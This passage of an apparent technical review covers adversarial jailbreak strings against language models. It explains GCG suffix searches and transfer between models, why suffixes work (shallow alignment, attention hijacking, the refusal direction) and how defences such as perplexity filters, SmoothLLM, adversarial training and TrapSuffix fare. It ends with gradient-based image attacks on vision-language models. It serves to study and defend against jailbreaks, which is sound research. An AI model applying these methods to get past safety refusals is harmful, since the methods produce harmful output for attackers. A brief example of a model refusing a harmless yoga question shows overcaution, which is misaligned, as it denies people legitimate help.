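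These rates are hard to reconcile with the results of Meade and colleagues, who found hardly any transfer to OpenChat or the Starling models. The two studies used different requests and judges, and possibly different system text. Liu and colleagues' table also gives no success rates for requests without a suffix, so the models may have answered some of these requests anyway. Llama-2 was the hardest target in both studies, so that finding is more reliable than either study's results on Starling.

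A string that doesn't work immediately on a second model can still be a useful starting point for a search there. Liu and colleagues searched on one model for a suffix that made the first word of an affirmative opening likely, then began a search on another model from that suffix. The two searches together took 500 steps, the same as ordinary GCG. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, this raised success on new requests from 19.5% to between 25% and 30% when the first search ran on Starling, Mistral or OpenChat, and to 39% when both searches ran on Llama-2 itself.

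Much of the improvement may come from splitting the search into two stages, since the gain was largest when no second model was involved. Suffixes from other models were still useful starting points, even when those models used a different tokenizer. The second stage needs the target's gradients, so the method can save an attacker time on an open model but can't be used on a closed one.

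## Why do these strings work, and what makes one carry over?

Researchers have tried to explain why these strings work by studying the first words of the reply, the attention that shapes those words, and the model's internal state just before it starts writing. Their explanations are mostly consistent with each other, but they better explain why a string works on one model than why it fails on a similar one.

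### Refusal depends on the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that alignment training mostly makes the beginning of a harmful answer unlikely and has less effect on the rest. They call this shallow safety alignment. In the extreme case, the model that won't reveal the murderer would never start a reply with "Sure", but if "Sure" were already there, it would name the murderer as readily as a model without alignment training.

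Refusals tend to start the same way. On HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". To measure the effect of such words alone, Qi and colleagues took the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, which had no safety training, and wrote the start of each reply for them, a technique called prefilling. Without prefilling, the two models gave harmful answers 69% and 85% of the time. When the reply already began "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates were 2% and 1%.

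A model can therefore learn to look safe by changing only the first few words of its replies, and the usual training does little to teach it more. The example replies people write for training don't include refusals that start halfway through a harmful answer. And a model that always opens with a refusal is almost never penalised for what it would have written after a different opening.

To see where training had changed the models, Qi and colleagues also compared the aligned and base versions' next-token probabilities at each token of harmful answers. The two differed much more over the first few tokens than later on.

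They then tested whether it would help to train a model to refuse even after it has started a harmful answer. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 examples. Half the time the target response was an immediate refusal, and half the time it was a harmful answer that switched to a refusal after 1 to 100 tokens.

| Attack | Success before the extra training | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens of a harmful answer prefilled | 42.1% | 2.8% |
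| 40 tokens of a harmful answer prefilled | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, on HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, on AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |

After the extra training, prefilling almost stopped working, but GCG kept half of its success on one set of requests and over a quarter on the other. If a suffix only produced an affirmative opening, the training should have reduced both attacks by about the same proportion. This difference fits the earlier finding that GCG suffixes still increase compliance when researchers write the opening themselves. Some of the improvement may come from additional practice at ordinary refusals rather than from making refusals deeper.

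A separate experiment supports the idea that the first tokens matter. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%. When Qi and colleagues repeated this with a strong penalty for changing the probabilities of the first five tokens and a weak one for later tokens, the rate rose to 4.6%.

These results come from small models from 2023 and 2024. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes safety alignment in current models as shallow, but it cites Qi and colleagues for that claim, so it adds little independent evidence.

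### The suffix takes over the model's attention

A few template tokens sit between the suffix and the reply, marking the start of the model's turn. The model computes the probabilities for its first word at the last of these tokens. The suffix can affect that computation only through attention, because no other part of the model carries information between token positions.

Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful GCG attacks on Gemma2-2B and stopped one group of later tokens at a time from attending to the suffix. Nearly every attack failed when they blocked the template tokens, while blocking the reply tokens only occasionally made an attack fail. Even when the researchers supplied the reply's affirmative opening, blocking the template tokens made more than 60% of the attacks fail for most suffixes.

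They also did the reverse, copying the attention output at the template tokens from a successful attack into a failed attack on the same request. Most of the failed attacks in the 300 pairs they tested then succeeded.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) suggests why these tokens matter so much. When the researchers inserted the marker for the model's turn partway through a harmful reply, the model's internal state distinguished harmful from harmless text much more clearly at the marker than at the last ordinary token. If the model's assessment of harm is strongest at these tokens, a suffix that controls them can have a large effect.

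To measure that control, Ben-Tov and colleagues used the fact that the attention output y at the last template token is a sum of vectors yᵢ, one from each token up to that point. Each vector depends on the token's internal state, the model's weights, and how much attention the token receives. The *dominance score* of a group of tokens T, such as the suffix, is its share of the total:

$$D_T = \frac{\left\langle \sum_{i \in T} y_i,\; y \right\rangle}{\lVert y \rVert^2}$$

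Suppose the suffix contributes (3, 1), the request contributes (1, −1), and nothing else contributes. The total is (4, 0), so the suffix scores 12/16 = 0.75 and the request scores 4/16 = 0.25. The second components cancel, so they don't count towards either score.

Ben-Tov and colleagues compared GCG suffixes with random text, irrelevant facts, formatting instructions and handwritten jailbreaks. Averaged over the upper half of the model's layers, the GCG suffixes' dominance score was about 1.5 times that of the others, while the harmful request's score fell sharply. They call this *hijacking*.

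Suffixes with higher dominance also tended to work on more requests. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between dominance and universality was 0.55 at layer 20, near its peak. (A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly.) The most universal suffixes all had unusually high dominance, but dominance leaves about 70% of the variation in universality rank unexplained. The relationship held even among attacks that the model refused, so high dominance isn't just a by-product of success.

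Two interventions give stronger evidence that attention is part of the cause. In the first, Ben-Tov and colleagues changed GCG's loss to favour suffixes that draw more attention from the template tokens. Each suffix was still optimised on a single request, but the average share of requests it worked on rose from 11% to 21% on Gemma2, from 2% to 9% on Llama 3.1 and from 35% to 39% on Qwen2.5.

In the second, they took the strongest 1% of attention links from the template tokens to the user's text and cut them to a tenth of their strength. GCG's success rate fell from 60% to 9% on Gemma2, 16% on Qwen2.5 and 24% on Llama 3.1, and scores on two general benchmarks fell by at most 2.2 points. The test used existing suffixes, though, and a new search on the altered model might find suffixes that work differently.

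Hijacking may also matter less for strings in other positions. The successful prefixes that Eddoubi and colleagues examined mostly drew less attention than the request. Attention and dominance are different measures, but this is some evidence that a string can work without dominating.

### The suffix moves the model away from refusal

At every token position, the model keeps a vector called an *activation*, which each layer updates. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction in these vectors that controls refusal. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and subtracted one average activation from the other:

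$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t \in H} x(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t \in S} x(t)$$

Here H is the harmful set, S is the harmless set, and x(t) is the activation for request t at a particular layer and template token. This gives one candidate vector for each combination of layer and template token. Arditi and colleagues kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on other requests while otherwise changing the model's behaviour least. The direction of this vector is the *refusal direction*.

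An average difference between two sets of requests could reflect many things besides refusal, so the researchers tested its effect on 13 open models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They removed the component of every activation along the refusal direction, which would turn an activation of (5, 1) into (0, 1) if the direction were (1, 0). The models then refused far fewer harmful requests. Adding the vector made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because the information could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

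Arditi and colleagues then tried a GCG-style suffix on Qwen 1.8B Chat with 128 harmful requests. Without the suffix, activations at the last token pointed strongly along the refusal direction, and adding random tokens barely changed this. With the adversarial suffix, the activations looked much like those for harmless requests.

Arditi and colleagues traced part of the change to eight attention heads, the separate units that make up a layer's attention. These heads contributed most to the refusal direction and normally attended to the harmful request. With the suffix in place, they attended to the suffix instead and contributed much less to refusal. This connects hijacking to the refusal direction, though Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that they analyzed only one suffix on one small model.

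### What predicts whether a suffix carries over

In October 2025, Ball and colleagues tested the role of the refusal direction on a much larger scale. They used Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-1B, Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B-Chat, with 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark. For each model, they made 100 GCG suffixes per request and tried each suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 combinations. A language model judged the replies, and a research assistant checked 2,000 of its judgments and agreed with 98.65% of them.

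Most of the study is therefore about transfer from one request to another on the same model. Ball and colleagues tried to predict it from three quantities:

- **Refusal connectivity** is how far the activation for the bare request points along the refusal direction.
- **Suffix push** is how much the suffix reduces that amount.
- **Orthogonal shift** is how far the suffix moves the activation sideways, at right angles to the refusal direction.

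Suppose the refusal direction is (1, 0) and a suffix moves the activation from (5, 1) to (2, 5). The refusal connectivity is 5, the suffix push is 5 − 2 = 3, and the orthogonal shift is 5 − 1 = 4.

Ball and colleagues put all three quantities into one regression for each model. Each coefficient below is the change in the log-odds of success when one quantity rises by one standard deviation and the others are at their averages.

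| Predictor | Qwen2.5 | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |

Suffix push was the strongest predictor on every model except Vicuna. One extra standard deviation of push multiplied the odds of success by about 3 on Llama 3.2 and 37 on Llama 2. Orthogonal shift predicted success on all four models when it was the only predictor, but its coefficient turned negative on two of them once the other predictors were included. Much of its apparent effect probably came from suffixes that moved the activation far in every direction.

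On its own, refusal connectivity significantly predicted success only on Vicuna. On Qwen2.5 and Llama 2, it was significant only when push was also included. Connectivity minus push is where the activation ends up along the refusal direction. For a given push, a request that starts further along also ends further along, so the model is more likely to refuse. Together, the two results may mean little more than that the end point affects whether the attack succeeds.

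That makes suffix push's strength as a predictor less surprising. It is measured from the model's state just before the reply, when refusal may already be largely determined, so it is close to a measurement of the outcome. Much of the outcome is still unexplained on some models, since the three predictors and their interactions accounted for 69% of the variation on Qwen2.5 but only 19% on Llama 3.2.

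Whether two requests had similar meanings, such as both being about fraud, mattered much less. Similarity between requests explained less than 5% of the variation on every model.

To test for cause, Ball and colleagues changed the requests and then the suffixes. They had Vicuna write ten new versions of each request and checked whether versions with a higher refusal connectivity were harder to attack. These versions were harder to attack, but the correlations were only −0.08 on Qwen2.5 and −0.18 on Llama 3.2. The instructions to Vicuna also allowed framings such as "hypothetically speaking", which could make a request easier to attack for other reasons.

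They then changed GCG's loss on Llama 3.2 to reward either suffix push or orthogonal shift, testing each reward on 20 requests at six strengths. The best setting for push raised the success rate from 1.4% to 2.1% (552 to 855 of 40,000 combinations). The best setting for orthogonal shift raised it from 1.5% to 2.7%, but in a smaller test (29 to 53 of 2,000). In both cases, the strongest rewards made the attack worse than ordinary GCG. These experiments support a causal role, but the gains are small in absolute terms and partly reflect picking the best of six settings.

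Cakar and colleagues optimised suffixes only against the refusal direction. These suffixes mostly avoided stock refusals but rarely produced harmful answers, whereas removing the direction inside the model produced harmful answers 62% of the time, as measured by HarmBench's classifier. A suffix can evidently weaken the refusal signal enough to change the wording of a reply without getting the model to answer the request.

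### Is one direction enough?

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent, instead of subtracting averages, to search for directions that control refusal in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. They found several in each model, including some that kept working independently when they intervened on the others. They also found *cones* of such directions. If two directions at right angles form the edges of a cone, any mixture of them with positive weights also controls refusal.

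A suffix that causes a shift orthogonal to Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction might still weaken refusal along another direction. This is one possible reason why rewarding orthogonal shift helped at all, although Ball and colleagues didn't test it.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 sets of requests. Some requests asked for harmful content, while others were incomplete or asked for something the model couldn't do. The directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 would mean identical. But adding any of them had nearly the same effect, which was to make the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, for example by citing a policy or asking for missing details.

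Removing directions showed the differences between them more clearly. Without the safety direction, models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests but still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. A single direction is therefore a good approximation of how models refuse the harmful requests that adversarial strings target, but it doesn't fully describe refusal.

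### From one model to another

The three explanations can be read as stages of one process. The template tokens attend to the suffix instead of the request, so the activation at those tokens moves away from refusal. The model then starts its reply with an affirmative opening and continues from it. Most of the evidence for this sequence comes from studying one model at a time.

Ball and colleagues tested transfer between only two models. Suffixes made on Llama 3.2 worked on Qwen2.5 more often than the reverse, which they describe as better transfer from a more aligned model to a less aligned one. But Qwen2.5 was also the easiest of the four models to attack with its own suffixes, so the difference may come from the target and not from the suffixes. Suffix push and refusal connectivity again predicted which Llama 3.2 suffixes worked on Qwen2.5, but there were too few successes in the other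 direction to find a pattern.

Shallow alignment doesn't explain the differences between models either. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers 42% of the time after only five prefilled tokens, so its refusals are shallow by Qi and colleagues' measure. Yet transferred strings almost never work on it. Its shallow refusals are evidently enough to resist these strings, as long as the strings can't change how the reply begins.

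It is also unclear why strings made on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 failed on the 13-billion version. Dominance and suffix push are both measured by running a particular model with the string, so a high value on one model doesn't guarantee a high value on another. The two versions have different weights and activations of different lengths, and a suffix may exploit details that only one of them has. But if that were the reason, we would also expect little transfer between unrelated models, and strings made on Vicuna and Guanaco had some effect on Google's PaLM-2.

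## Do appended strings still work against current models and defences?

In 2026, adversarial strings still break some open models when the attacker has the weights, but in published tests they rarely transfer to most of the commercial models released since 2025. Most defences against them exploit weaknesses that readable jailbreaks don't have. For example, the strings are very improbable text, and many stop working when a few characters change.

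### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter blocks prompts that contain very improbable text. *Perplexity* measures how improbable a text's tokens are on average, according to a language model:

$$\text{ppl}(x_{1:n}) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1})\Big)$$

If the four tokens of an ordinary phrase have probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the phrase has a perplexity of about 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Four tokens of an adversarial string might have probabilities of 0.001, 0.0001, 0.002 and 0.0005, which gives a perplexity of about 1,800. The eight tokens together have a perplexity of only 84, so a filter that averages over the whole prompt can miss a short adversarial string. A windowed filter avoids this by checking each short stretch of text separately.

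Jain and colleagues tested both versions on GCG strings with five open models. They set the threshold just high enough to let every bare AdvBench request through. The windowed filter caught all the strings, and the whole-prompt filter missed at most 1%. But the filters also flagged 6% to 9% of ordinary instructions on average. Jain and colleagues consider rejecting that many untenable, and suggest sending flagged prompts to a further check instead.

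Jain and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the filter and searched for strings that had low perplexity and also made the model begin with an affirmative reply. GCG struggled to achieve both. Even at the string length that worked best for the attacker, only 32% of strings passed the windowed filter. As Jain and colleagues point out, this result depends on the search methods of 2023, and stronger ones now exist.

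An attacker can also avoid the filter by writing readable text. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a perplexity filter on 3,000 readable jailbreak attempts. The filter detected none of them at any of five thresholds, and 346 succeeded. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) also reports that perplexity filters catch unreadable attacks but miss readable ones, and warns that they can raise false alarms on code, web addresses and mathematics. The filter needs little extra computation because the model already calculates the token probabilities.

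### Changing the prompt before the model reads it

*SmoothLLM* (2023) is a defence that relies on how easily small changes break the strings. Inserting random characters amounting to 10% of a GCG suffix, or overwriting a stretch of that length, cut the suffix's success rate on AdvBench to below 1%. The defence makes several copies of each prompt, changes random characters in each copy, and runs the model on all of them. It then checks whether most of the replies comply or refuse, and returns one reply from the majority.

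If each randomly altered copy of a GCG prompt still has a 10% chance of getting a harmful reply, the chance that at least three of five copies get one is under 1%. If each altered copy of a readable jailbreak has an 80% chance, the chance of a harmful majority is 94%. An attacker who knows about the defence can't predict which characters will change, but can look for prompts that still work with typos.

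Each extra copy of the prompt requires another run of the model, and the changes made to the copies also affect ordinary prompts. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) describes the trade-off between safety and ordinary performance as unfavourable, and proposes changes that preserve the prompt's meaning.

Paraphrasing is one such change. When Jain and colleagues had ChatGPT reword each prompt, GCG's success on Vicuna fell from 79% to 5%, the same rate as with no attack. Paraphrasing also lowered the quality of answers to ordinary instructions by about 10% to 15%. An attacker who has the paraphraser's weights can make it repeat the appended string, but this is probably much harder without them.

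They also tried splitting tokens into smaller pieces at random, such as "studying" into "study" and "ing". This reduced GCG's success rate on Vicuna only to 52%, and Vicuna complied with 11% of requests that had no appended string, up from 6%. An attack designed to survive the splitting did no better than ordinary GCG on Vicuna or Guanaco.

*Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), a survey of attacks and defences, describes another defence that deletes tokens from a prompt one at a time, runs a safety filter on the full prompt and each shortened version, and accepts the prompt only if every version passes. If the deletions start at the end and the suffix has 20 tokens, the 20th deletion leaves the bare request. The defence therefore blocks the request whatever tokens the suffix contains, provided that the filter recognises the bare request and the suffix isn't longer than the deletion limit.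 But with a limit of 20 deletions, each prompt needs 21 checks, and a single false alarm blocks a harmless prompt.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training creates attacks during training and teaches the model to refuse despite them. It is a standard defence for image classifiers, but GCG is too slow to run at every training step, so Jain and colleagues used harmful prompts written by people instead. This did almost nothing against optimised attacks, and the resulting model still complied with 95% of attacked requests.

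One way to reduce the compute needed for adversarial training is to perturb the embeddings instead of the tokens. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) introduces such a method, CAT, and reports that its attacks take orders of magnitude less compute. Models trained to resist these perturbations also resisted GCG strings much better, even though their training included none. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) simulates attacks by removing the refusal direction from the model's activations, and also reports better resistance with less compute.

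*Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compares CAT with R2D2, which trains on token attacks, and with the paper's own method, SafeMLLM. SafeMLLM optimises vectors placed before the request, which stand in for an image, and vectors placed after it, which stand in for a suffix. The table gives average attack success rates on six older vision-language models.

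| Attack | No defence | R2D2 | CAT | SafeMLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG suffix | 59% | 23% | 10% | 0% |
| AutoDAN (readable text) | 81% | 41% | 26% | 0.2% |
| Adversarial image | 64% | 32% | 20% | 1.5% |

The attacker had the weights of the defended models, so the results don't just show that old strings fail. However, the text attacks were GCG and AutoDAN, and stronger searches might do better. The comparison on images also favours SafeMLLM, because R2D2 and CAT trained only the language model, before it was connected to the vision encoder.

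Adversarial training can make a model refuse too much. When Yin and colleagues left ordinary questions out of this training, the 13-billion-parameter InstructBLIP scored 2.0 out of 10 for helpfulness on harmless questions. It scored 7.3 when they included ordinary questions.

A provider can also train a separate safety filter this way, without changing the chat model. In *Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training*, Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2024) perturbed only the last layer of such filters, which took 25% to 33% of the usual processor time. The filters recognised GCG prompts with 97% to 100% accuracy.

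### Setting traps for the search

In February 2026, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *TrapSuffix*, proposed a defence against the search itself. (They have since renamed it Snare.) They choose about 100 tokens that are rare in ordinary text and fine-tune a small set of added weights, called an adapter, with four aims:

- A suffix with a trap token should have a lower attack loss than a random suffix.
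- Its loss should still be too high to produce a harmful answer.
- The gradient should favour trap tokens as swaps.
- A trap suffix should lead to a harmless reply that doesn't look like a refusal, so that attacks that stop when refusals disappear stop too early.

For instance, a trap suffix might have a loss of 2 when a random suffix has a loss of 2.5. A search would select the trap suffix, but the model would still be unlikely to produce the affirmative opening. If an attack succeeds anyway, trap tokens in the string may show that a search produced it.

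Du and colleagues tested five attacks on three open models with 100 requests each. The table shows four of the attacks, averaged over the three models. JSAA searches without gradients, and Transfer loosens the target response to help strings work on other models. WildGuard is a separate model that checks prompts before the chat model sees them.

| Attack | No defence | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM | WildGuard | TrapSuffix, untraced harmful replies | TrapSuffix, all harmful replies |
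|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 35% | 5% | 4% | 0% | 2% | 3% |
| AutoDAN | 46% | 46% | 38% | 2% | 0.3% | 1% |
| JSAA | 85% | 85% | 51% | 0% | 2% | 5% |
| Transfer | 69% | 38% | 17% | 0.3% | 0% | 30% |

Average attack success fell from 53% to 1%. (The abstract gives the second figure as "below 0.01%", apparently because the results table lists it as the fraction 0.01.) The 1% excludes harmful replies to strings that contain a trap token, which are counted as successes for the defence. With those included, the 1,500 attempts produced 124 harmful replies, or 8%, of which 109 were traceable. A traceable attack still gives the user a harmful answer. Tracing is useful to a provider who can block the prompt or investigate the account, but it doesn't help against someone running the model on their own computer.

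To test an informed attacker, Du and colleagues barred GCG from using some or all of the trap tokens, and separately gave it up to 4,000 steps. GCG never succeeded against the defended Qwen2.5-7B. This is limited evidence for the defence, because GCG succeeded on only 16% of 25 requests when the model had no defence. The test also left out Transfer and JSAA, which succeeded on about 90% of requests to the undefended model. GCG still failed every time when Du and colleagues removed any one or two of the four aims from the training, so the experiment doesn't show that the traps stopped it. The training and test requests also seem to overlap, since both come from the same set of 100.

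Strings made on the original models never worked on the adapted versions, and strings made on the adapted versions had little effect on the originals. An adapter could therefore protect a model against strings already in circulation. But strings often fail to transfer between closely related models anyway, so the traps may not be why these strings failed.

Adding the adapter to the source model had mixed effects on how often its strings worked on other architectures. With LLaMA-3-8B as the source, the success rate fell from 21% to 8% on four other open models and from 15% to 11% on three closed models. With Qwen2.5-7B as the source, it rose from 10% to 14.5% on open models and didn't change on closed models. An attacker can therefore still use a defended model to make strings for other models.

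TrapSuffix had a modest effect on ordinary use, lowering scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 0.7 to 4.2 points. Its adapter takes about 16 megabytes of memory and adds almost no delay, whereas WildGuard takes 29 gigabytes and 2.3 seconds, and SmoothLLM takes 39 seconds. WildGuard let through the fewest harmful replies in the table, so the main advantage of TrapSuffix is that it uses little memory and adds little delay.

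### Defences that only work on text

Token splitting, token deletion and TrapSuffix all need a vocabulary of separate tokens, so they have no direct counterpart for pixels. Perplexity filters depend on next-token probabilities, which pixels also lack. Researchers have built other detectors for adversarial images, but Jain and colleagues note that attackers have broken detectors for image classifiers, even when the detector's weights were secret. They expect an image attack to be able to evade a detector and still achieve its original goal fairly easily, because it can adjust many continuous values.

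The other defences more closely resemble those used against adversarial images. SmoothLLM adapts randomised smoothing, an existing defence for image classifiers, and paraphrasing resembles passing an image through a generative model to remove the perturbation. Adversarial training works on both kinds of input, as the SafeMLLM results show.

### Open models released since 2025

White-box attacks on recent open models have given very uneven results. Tan and colleagues' short GCG search against GPT-OSS-20B succeeded on 4% of AdvBench requests and 12% of harmful coding requests. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) found that GCG succeeded about as often as the bare request on Gemma and Llama 3.1, although its search stopped early when progress stalled, which may have lowered the rate. But a low GCG score on a 2025 model may only reflect a weak search, since *Claudini*'s algorithms got most harmful requests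 past the safeguard classifier related to GPT-OSS-20B.

Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, tested GCG for hijacking AI agents, a different task from jailbreaking. They planted an instruction in data the agent would read, such as a calendar entry, with 15 optimised tokens on each side. Agents running on Qwen3-4B, an open model from 2025, carried out the instruction 23% of the time. In two of the four settings, the plain instruction worked 20% to 25% of the time without optimised tokens, so some of this success did not depend on them. Choosing token swaps at random also worked about as well as using the gradient to choose them. TAP, which has a language model write readable injections, succeeded 45% of the time.

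### Transfer to commercial models

Hofer and colleagues then tested other models with strings that had worked on Qwen3-4B. The strings succeeded 22% to 36% of the time on larger Qwen3 models, but almost never on most commercial models. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a similar drop for jailbreak strings. GCG succeeded on 98% of requests to GPT-3.5 on a single try, but on only 1% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

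| Target | Test | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | Jailbreak, *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Jailbreak, *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* | 1% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Jailbreak, Du and colleagues, three undefended source models | 3% to 11% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Jailbreak, Du and colleagues, same sources | 1% to 22% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent hijacking, Hofer and colleagues | Below 2% |
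| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Agent hijacking, Hofer and colleagues | 2% to 8% |

The choice of source model still matters. Strings made on Qwen2.5-7B worked on 22% of requests to Gemini 2.0 Flash, while strings made on Vicuna-13B worked on only 1%. Du and colleagues' table doesn't give success rates for the same requests without the strings, so some may have succeeded anyway.

A model can resist transferred strings and still be vulnerable to other automated attacks. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* also lists an attack called "Adaptive", which succeeded on 12% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 on a single try and 44% within its query limit. GCG reached 2% within its limit. The name "Adaptive" suggests the random-search method of Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, which uses feedback from the target.

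It is also unclear why transfer is so low. Providers may have trained their models on attacks like GCG or added filters, and tests through the public interface can't distinguish between these explanations. The source models were small, and none of these tests used strings from *Claudini*'s stronger searches. The newest commercial models in the table date from 2025, and all the figures come from research papers, not the laboratories' system cards. The figures are therefore weak evidence about the flagship models of 2026.

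## Why is an image easier to optimise than a string of text?

An attacker can use the same loss for an image as for a string, namely the negative log-probability of an affirmative opening such as "Sure, here is the name of the murderer". The two problems differ only in what the attacker may change. For a suffix s of 20 tokens and an image x, they are

$$\min_{s \in \{1,\dots,V\}^{20}} \mathcal{L}(s) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_{x \in [0,255]^{d}} \mathcal{L}(x)$$

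where V is the size of the vocabulary and d is the number of pixel values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value.

In the common VLM design, every calculation between the pixels and the loss is smooth, so one backward pass gives the gradient for every pixel value. The attacker can move each value slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the result is still an image. Stored pixels are discrete too, as whole numbers from 0 to 255, but rounding changes a value by at most half a level. With text, the nearest token's embedding may be far from the vector the attacker wants.

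### Projected gradient descent

Most image attacks use *projected gradient descent* (PGD). *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, traces it to *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, a paper about fooling neural networks with small changes to their input. It works as follows:

1. Start from random noise or an ordinary picture.
2. Run the model forward and backward to get the gradient of the loss for every pixel value.
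3. Move every pixel value by a small fixed step α in the direction that lowers the loss.
4. If a value has left the allowed range, move it back to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection.
5. Repeat, often for hundreds or thousands of steps.

In symbols,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal{B}}\big(x^{t} - \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_{x^{t}}\mathcal{L})\big)$$

where Π is the projection and 𝓑 is the set of allowed images. The formula uses only the sign of the gradient, so a pixel value with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a large gradient. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) gives the formula with a plus sign, because an attack on an image classifier raises the loss on the correct label. A jailbreak lowers the loss on a chosen reply.

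If the picture has to keep its appearance, no pixel value may end up more than a limit ε away from its original. Otherwise, the projection only keeps values between 0 and 255. Suppose three pixel values start at 120, 200 and 254, each step changes a value by one level, and the loss falls if the first value decreases and the others increase.

| | First value | Second value | Third value |
|---|---|---|---|
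| Start | 120 | 200 | 254 |
| After one step | 119 | 201 | 255 |
| After two steps | 118 | 202 | 255 |
| After three steps, with a limit of 2 | 118 | 202 | 255 |
| After three steps, without a limit | 117 | 203 | 255 |

A malicious user has no need for a limit, but a third party may need one to keep the picture inconspicuous.

### Why size alone is not the reason

An image can hold far more information than a suffix. One token from a vocabulary of 32,000 holds log₂ 32,000 ≈ 15 bits, so a 20-token suffix holds about 300. An image with about 150,000 pixel values, at 8 bits each, holds about 1.2 million bits, or 4,000 times as many as the suffix. Even if each pixel value can change by at most 16 levels in either direction, it still has up to 33 possible settings, and the image holds about 760,000 bits.

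But more room doesn't make a search easy. A string of about 80,000 tokens would hold as many bits as the image, but GCG would still change one token per step and run 512 tests to choose the change. In ARCA's tests, giving the earlier text searches ten times the necessary tokens helped only moderately.

| | Suffix, with GCG | Image, with PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Parts the attacker can change | 20 tokens | 150,528 pixel values |
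| Options for each part | 32,000 | 256 |
| Use of the gradient | Shortlists swaps | Determines the next image |
| Further tests in each step | 512 | None |
| Parts changed in each step | 1 | Nearly all |

The large number of pixel values helps because the attacker can follow the gradient for all of them at once. Suppose that moving any one value by one level changes the loss by 0.00001. Moving all 150,528 in the right directions then lowers the loss by about 1.5, which makes the affirmative opening about 4.5 times as likely. This estimate assumes that the gradient stays roughly constant over the step. That is reasonable for a change of one level, but not for a token swap, which can overshoot as "blue" did in the worked example for GCG.

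### What image attacks achieved

Carlini and colleagues started PGD from random noise, put practically no limit on how much the pixels could change, and ran it for at most 500 steps. As in their text tests, the goal was to make the reply contain a chosen toxic phrase. The image attack succeeded every time on LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of MiniGPT-4, whereas their best text attack on Vicuna succeeded 8% of the time. MiniGPT-4 contains Vicuna with its weights frozen, so the images got past much the same alignment training that had withstood most of the text attacks.

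The images also ended up close to the noise they started from. LLaVA needed the smallest changes. Carlini and colleagues call it ten times more vulnerable than the other models, although the average distances in their table differ by a factor of only 3 to 4.5. Getting a model to produce a chosen phrase is a narrower goal than getting it to answer a harmful request. Their images also got models to answer some such requests, but the one answer they discuss in detail, on getting away with murder, was poor advice.

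In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) tested whether one image could work for many requests. They ran PGD for 5,000 steps to make an image that raised the model's probability of producing 66 derogatory sentences, without using any requests or affirmative openings. They then showed the image to MiniGPT-4 with 40 harmful instructions and read ten replies to each. The table gives the share of harmful replies.

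| Added input | Attacks on identity groups | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary picture | 26% | 49% | 50% | 20% |
| Adversarial image, limit of 16 levels | 62% | 59% | 80% | 50% |
| Adversarial image, no limit | 79% | 91% | 84% | 63% |
| Adversarial string of 32 tokens | 59% | 69% | 24% | 27% |

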